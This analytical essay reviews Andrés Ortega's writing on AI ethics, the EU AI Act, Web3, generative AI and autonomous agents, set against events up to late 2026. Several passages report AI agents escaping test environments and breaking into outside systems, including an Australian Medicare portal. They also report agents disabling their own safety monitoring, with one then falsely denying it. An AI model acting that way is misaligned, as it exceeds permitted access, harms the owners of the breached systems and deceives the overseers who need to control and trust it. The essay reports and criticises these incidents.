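Ortega thinks the growing autonomy of machines is the ethical problem specific to AI. He thinks many of the others are older problems that AI makes worse. Biased software, for example, often comes from bad statistics, and manipulative political advertising from a lack of values. He writes that the "most interesting" answer to autonomy is to give machines human values, though he admits that this is extremely hard. He seems to have picked the right problem. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and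 Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

His answer is less settled than it looks, because he also says that AI must always remain under human control. Building in good values and keeping control each matter most when the other fails, so a cautious developer would want both. That developer would still have to decide which to rely on when a machine resists an order because of the values it has learned, a case Ortega does not discuss.

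### Who pays for the ethics

Large companies shaped the debate on AI ethics and paid for much of it, while small ones lacked the means to take part. Ortega cites a report that Google had given £17 million to Oxford University alone, and says that Google and its sister company DeepMind had supported work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute. He distinguishes "constructive" funding from gifts that seem meant to clean up the donor's image, and cites the $350 million that MIT received from Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, as an example of the second. He gives no test for telling the two apart, so the classification rests on his impression of the donors.

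His remedy is more useful. He wants companies to keep funding AI ethics, since "the more input, the better", but argues that anyone who demands transparency from AI should also demand it from that funding. This would have been a good place to mention his own connection with Telefónica, whose proposals he praises as constructive a little over a year after curating an exhibition for its foundation.

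He is firmer about self-regulation, which he says was already proving insufficient in practice. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 86 percent of executives in several countries said they had seen ethically questionable uses of AI in their own company in the previous two or three years. The survey doesn't show how serious these uses were, but it is awkward for companies that ask the public to trust their judgement. Ortega does concede to them that technology moves faster than governments can. He concludes that the twenty-first century needs new legal instruments, but doesn't say what they would be.

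### From principles to the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and Ortega's paper on it came out two weeks later. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict conditions for high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. It required chatbot providers to tell users that they were talking to a machine, and it added no new duties for most other systems, such as spam filters.

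Ortega called the European Commission's draft the strictest AI proposal yet, and doubted that it would work. He thought its definition of AI was unclear and that nobody could guarantee the transparency it required, because people understood less and less of what happened inside some systems. European companies, usually smaller than their American and Chinese rivals, had fewer staff to prove that they complied. The Commission had also left out the effect of AI on jobs, which he considered the public's main fear.

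Ortega's most basic objection was to having a general AI law at all. He compared it to a single law on "cars" that would have to cover drunk driving, emissions, parking and road tax. His 2020 paper contains a good example of the alternative, the rules that a German government commission proposed for self-driving vehicles in 2017. Under those rules, a car must sacrifice property before people, may not choose between potential victims by age or sex, and must record whether the human or the computer was driving. Engineers can test a car against such rules, but legislators who write them one activity at a time will always lag behind a technology that people use for everything.

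Ortega predicted that the draft's rules and definitions would "surely" prove useless within a few years. He was partly right, because the draft regulated applications rather than AI itself, as he had noticed, and few of its rules suited ChatGPT, which arrived in late 2022 as a single system with many uses. But legislators added duties for general-purpose models before adopting the law in 2024, and the Commission is now trying to enforce those duties.

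### Is regulation power?

The 2020 paper ends with the sentence "La regulación es poder" ("regulation is power"). Ortega's evidence was the GDPR, which many non-European companies had to obey. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in the large European market often finds it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make several versions of a product.

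Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). In October, the Commission's AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

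On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission had only sent questions and was still assessing the answers.

The EU has some power if it can question two of the leading American laboratories when Europe has no equal of either. It is uncertain whether it can also punish them, because the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts have questioned that reading. If the experts are right, the law has a serious gap, because the EU's leverage comes from the sale of a product and an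 autonomous system can do damage before it goes on sale.

Torreblanca objects more broadly that regulatory leadership is not enough if Europe lacks the technology to back it. He argues that Europeans assumed for years that they could use advanced digital services under their own rules without building a comparable industry, and that Washington has since learned to use this dependence against those rules. In February 2025 President Trump told his Commerce and Treasury secretaries to respond to European "regulatory extortions". The same year, after the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, Microsoft withdrew email services from the court's prosecutor. A regulator whose office runs on American software has to consider the risk of losing it before fining an American company. Torreblanca still wants the EU to enforce its laws firmly, because enforcement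 is one of its few sources of leverage and giving way would invite more pressure.

Ortega shares most of this. He wrote in 2021 that "referees don't win games", and that the EU would have trouble imposing its rules without a strong AI industry. *The EU regulates, the US rules* (Ortega, 2024) repeats the line about referees, and is closer to a complaint than the confident last line of 2020. In it he blames Europe's weakness on five things: the loss of trained people to the United States, an unfinished single market, too little venture capital, no defence industry on a European scale, and no companies big enough to rival the American and Chinese giants.

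One of his examples in the 2024 column supports the opposite view. The EU made manufacturers adopt a single charging port for mobile phones, and the port is becoming a global norm even though, he notes, Europe no longer makes phones. A regulator can therefore change an industry worldwide without having a strong industry at home. Its power to set rules comes from having customers that suppliers need, while industrial strength matters more for who earns the money and who can withstand retaliation. This power is harder to use with AI than with chargers, because a company can keep its newest model out of Europe for a while and its government may support it.

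### The gap between Washington and Brussels

Ortega warned in 2020 that if the United States and Europe could not agree on the basics, others would fill the gap and China would find it easier to spread its own rules. That disagreement has since emerged. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

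It is less clear that China is filling the gap. Chinese models have spread, even among American companies, but a company that downloads a Chinese model does not adopt Chinese law. The Elcano analysts Arnal and Jorge (2023), in *Inteligencia artificial (i)*, instead predicted that the Brussels effect would be weaker for AI than for privacy. They warned that diverging rules could partly reverse globalisation and widen the differences in how well countries protect human rights. Their forecast seems closer to the position in late 2026, when there are several sets of rules and none that everyone accepts.

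Where public rules are missing or do not apply, companies decide for themselves what to test, how to contain it and what to disclose. Ortega had already found such self-regulation insufficient. He thought the two sides needed to agree only on a common minimum. A duty to report promptly when an AI system breaks into someone else's computers might be a realistic start, since neither side would have to accept the other's view of privacy.

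## Generative AI, autonomous agents and democracy, 2022 to 2026

In *Will Web3 save liberal democracy?*, a column published by the Elcano Royal Institute on 22 February 2022, Ortega looked at a more radical idea than regulating the big technology companies, an internet that neither companies nor governments could control. He concluded that it remained to be seen whether Web3 would save liberal democracy. He called it "a project, a utopia, rather than a reality" for the time being, and thought the big companies might still curb it or take it over.

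### An internet without owners

Tim Berners-Lee launched the web in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. It was decentralised, but people could do little more than read it. From about 1999 they could also post, bank and watch videos online. Ortega writes that users' data created the value, while a few companies took most of the money. By his figures, half of all internet traffic outside China had gone through six American companies since 2019.

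Web3 would run on blockchains, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many computers keep copies of it and agree on each new entry under fixed rules, so no single owner can rewrite it. In principle, people could then own what they post and deal directly with one another. Ortega takes the political case from Gavin Wood, who coined the term in 2014 and called Web3 "the only way I can see of safeguarding the liberal world". Wood was recommending his own project, as he was running the Web3 Foundation.

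Most of Ortega's doubts are practical. Web3 might use more electricity, mobile networks were not ready for it, and users would have to buy digital tokens to navigate it, which could create new inequalities. People would also have to label dozens of exabytes of existing content, much of it by hand. The labelling belongs to a different project, Berners-Lee's older "Semantic Web", in which machines could read the meaning of a page without any need for a blockchain. Ortega treats the two projects as one, probably because both have been called Web 3.0.

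He treats tokens only as an entry fee, but in many blockchain projects they also carry votes, so whoever buys the most has the most say. Shareholders run companies this way, but it seems ill-suited to rescuing democracy. Blockchain is also less private than he suggests by calling it "anonymised". On most public blockchains, anyone can read every transaction, and police who connect an address to a name can read that person's whole transaction history.

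Some of his earlier columns for The Globalist also show how little decentralisation would solve. In March 2018 he wrote about "psychographic advertising", which fits political messages to people's psychological profiles. Web3 might help by leaving no platform able to collect those profiles. In March 2021 he wrote about the Western and Eastern surveillance devices that helped the army carry out its coup in Myanmar. Even with a decentralised network, an army can seize phones and cut cables. In December 2017 he had wanted the public, social media companies and governments to tackle disinformation together. But none of them can take a false story down from a network that nobody controls.

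His caution about Web3 was sensible. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after the column, and attention moved to generative AI, which favours concentration because few companies can afford the data centres that the strongest models need.

### Correlations and explanations

A year after ChatGPT appeared, Ortega (2023) asked in *Artificial, sí; pero ¿inteligencia?*, an essay for Fundación Telefónica's magazine Telos, whether such systems deserve to be called intelligent. He has little difficulty with "artificial", which means made by humans, although machines now make artificial things too. His grandfather, Ortega y Gasset, considered humans essentially technical beings. Nobody agrees on what intelligence is. Ortega finds the Spanish Royal Academy's definitions "poor and incomplete", and when he asked ChatGPT, it described intelligence as a characteristic of living beings.

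Ortega thinks ChatGPT has a "statistical intelligence" that establishes correlations, not explanations. It answers so much like a person that he considers the Turing test obsolete. A machine passes that test if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. But he thinks ChatGPT does not know what it is saying, or that it is talking to a human, or even what a human is. He cites the linguist Emily Bender's name for language models, "stochastic parrots". Following the writer Simon Winchester, he takes knowledge to be information that someone has processed, put in context and understood, and concludes that machines share information more than knowledge.

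"Statistical" is a fair description of how a language model starts out. In training it guesses the next word in an enormous number of passages, and after each guess the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the right word more likely. But this process alone doesn't show what the model has learned. A model that has to complete sums can memorise the ones it has seen or learn to add, and only learning to add works on new sums. Developers have also added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a correct solution over one that only looks likely.

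Open problems in mathematics are a good test of AI because nobody has written down the answer for a model to repeat. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

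A fast computer can refute a conjecture by searching many cases for one where it fails. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Most of the rest needed a proof rather than a search, and a proof is a chain of reasons in which each step follows from earlier ones. It is hard to see how a system that found only correlations could produce proofs so often, so Ortega's contrast fails in the form he gave it.

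A weaker version of it may survive. Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis, who left academia to found a machine-learning company, says his best theorem is one he never wrote down, although the proof felt obvious to him. He had understanding without a published proof, whereas a machine's proof can leave mathematicians knowing that something is true before they see why. Human proofs do this too, so the difference is one of degree.

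Working mathematicians evidently find these systems useful. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures are probably undercounts, since authors can use AI without mentioning it.

### Is general AI a different thing?

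Ortega distinguishes weak AI, which does specific tasks, from strong or general AI (AGI), which would do everything people do and soon do it better. AGI would also learn more like children do, without needing so much data. He objects to those who blur generative and general AI as if one led gradually to the other, "when they are two very different things". He leaves open whether AGI will ever come, writing that it does not exist "yet?", with a question mark, and tells readers to stay alert. In an article in the same issue of Telos on the road to a safe and sustainable general AI, Richard Benjamins, Telefónica's head of AI, assumes that AGI is achievable.

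The sharp division was already hard to defend in 2023, because ChatGPT could translate, write and code, which are all among Ortega's examples of weak AI. He half admits this when he says that people ask an AI to perform a task "(or several)". Since then, general-purpose models have become able to do more and more of the tasks on his list and many that are not on it, which looks a lot like the gradual progress he denied. He cites Noam Chomsky and Marvin Minsky among those who thought that the present approach would never lead to AGI, but Minsky died in 2016, before anyone had built a large language model, so his doubts were about other systems.

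Ortega's question of whether AGI could "generate new logics" is still open. In the mathematical results of 2026, the machines worked on questions people had asked, under rules of proof people already accepted. His remark that AI does not ask itself why fits these results better than his claim about explanations does.

He then suggests that comparing AI with humans may be a mistake. Combined with robotics and biology, a strong AI might do things that no human had imagined possible. People could understand such an intelligence only if intelligence is universal, which he thinks is not guaranteed. He cites Christian Hugo Hoffmann's definition of universal intelligence as a tendency of things to organise themselves into ever more complex forms, of which the human mind would be one example. This definition is too vague to test, since a snowflake might meet it. Ortega's suggestion is still useful,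 because although philosophers care a good deal whether a system thinks as people do, anyone deciding whether to give it a password needs to know what it can do and how it behaves.

### The imminent danger

Ortega considered autonomous agents an "imminent" danger. These are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. He expected them to be useful and even creative, but also destructive. He doubted that AI was intelligent, but this is consistent with his warning because an agent can do damage without understanding anything.

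War is his clearest case. Weapons with even weak AI, he writes, can make lethal decisions faster than the best soldier or general, and the danger is greater if the other side has them too. An army that waits for an officer to approve each shot is slower than one that doesn't, so both sides have a reason to remove the officer even if both would prefer to keep one. The argument is strong for air defence and drones, where seconds matter, but weaker for generals, whose most important decisions usually allow more time and who have more to lose from a quick mistake.

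In civilian life, OpenAI's disclosures support the warning. By 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

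Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are more worrying, although they did less visible harm. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

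These cases show a kind of failure that Ortega's essay leaves out. He writes about agents that replace workers or kill enemies, which is roughly what their owners would want. The OpenAI agents went beyond what their owner wanted, apparently because they treated a restriction as another obstacle to finishing the task. Ortega's earlier call to build human values into machines addresses this problem more directly, since an agent that cared about the purpose of the monitoring would have no reason to look for a way around it. The cases do not show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose what to publish and 19 cases could be many or very few depending on how many tasks its agents carried out.

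### Who works for whom

The essay also includes a forecast about work, which Ortega credits to Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur and the author of a beginner's guide to autonomous agents. Schlicht calculated that within two to five years most people would work for an agent instead of a human. The summary printed with the essay omits his name and states outright that this will happen "in the next few years", so anyone who read only the summary would take it for Ortega's own prediction. Ortega also quotes developers at NVIDIA, who found it easy to imagine exponential growth in automation across every industry once agents became reliable. NVIDIA sells the chips that agents run on, and Ortega should have treated its optimism with more suspicion.

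Counting from 2023, Schlicht's period runs from 2025 to 2028. In December 2026 most people do not work for an agent, and two years is a short time for that to change. A delivery rider whose app assigns orders and grades the results comes close, depending on what "work for" means, but the app applies rules that a company wrote. Programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily, mostly give the agent tasks and check its work instead.

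Two studies from 2026 measured how AI affects programmers' output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled for each developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not keep pace, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

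The gap between 180 and 30 fits Otero-Iglesias's point that a job is more than its automatable tasks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and get the product to customers. A weakness of the first study is that developers ordered to double a number can split their work into smaller pieces. However, the rate of reversals held steady, which suggests that they were not simply producing poor work.

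Neither study answers the question in Ortega's 2016 book, whether new jobs will make up for lost ones, because neither counted jobs. If each programmer produces twice as much, a firm needs half as many programmers when demand for software stays the same, and as many as before when demand doubles. The weak growth in downloads is a small sign that demand does not rise automatically with supply, but download figures exclude the software that companies write for their own use. Programmers are also just one well-paid occupation, so the findings may not apply to others. Answering Ortega's question would require tracking what people who lost work to AI did next and counting the new occupations that nobody could name in 2016.

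### Devices that help people not to think

Ortega also fears that people will think less for themselves. He writes that people don't retain what they read on a screen, because they know they can look it up again, and no longer remember telephone numbers, because their phones store them. He calls this "digital amnesia". He cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* for the idea that people might come to want devices that help them not to think, and asks what happens if human intelligence becomes less useful, even to humans. He has some hope for a symbiosis between brain and machine. He also thinks even the strongest AI may never attain wisdom, but he gives no test for wisdom, so the claim is weakly supported.

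Telephone numbers are a poor example, because a person who no longer has to memorise them loses very little. The loss is greater when a machine also writes the argument and draws the conclusion. In programming, for example, agents produce code faster than people can review it, and reviewing it well takes much the same knowledge as writing it. If beginners leave the writing to agents from the start, it is not obvious how the next generation of reviewers will learn.

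Ortega does not connect this fear with democracy in the essay, but it can be extended to voters. A voter who asks an AI system whether a pension reform is fair has to judge a fluent answer, often with less knowledge than a programmer has when reviewing a pull request, and cannot test it. Web3 would not have helped, because it would have changed who owns the voter's data, and the voter would still have had to judge the answer.
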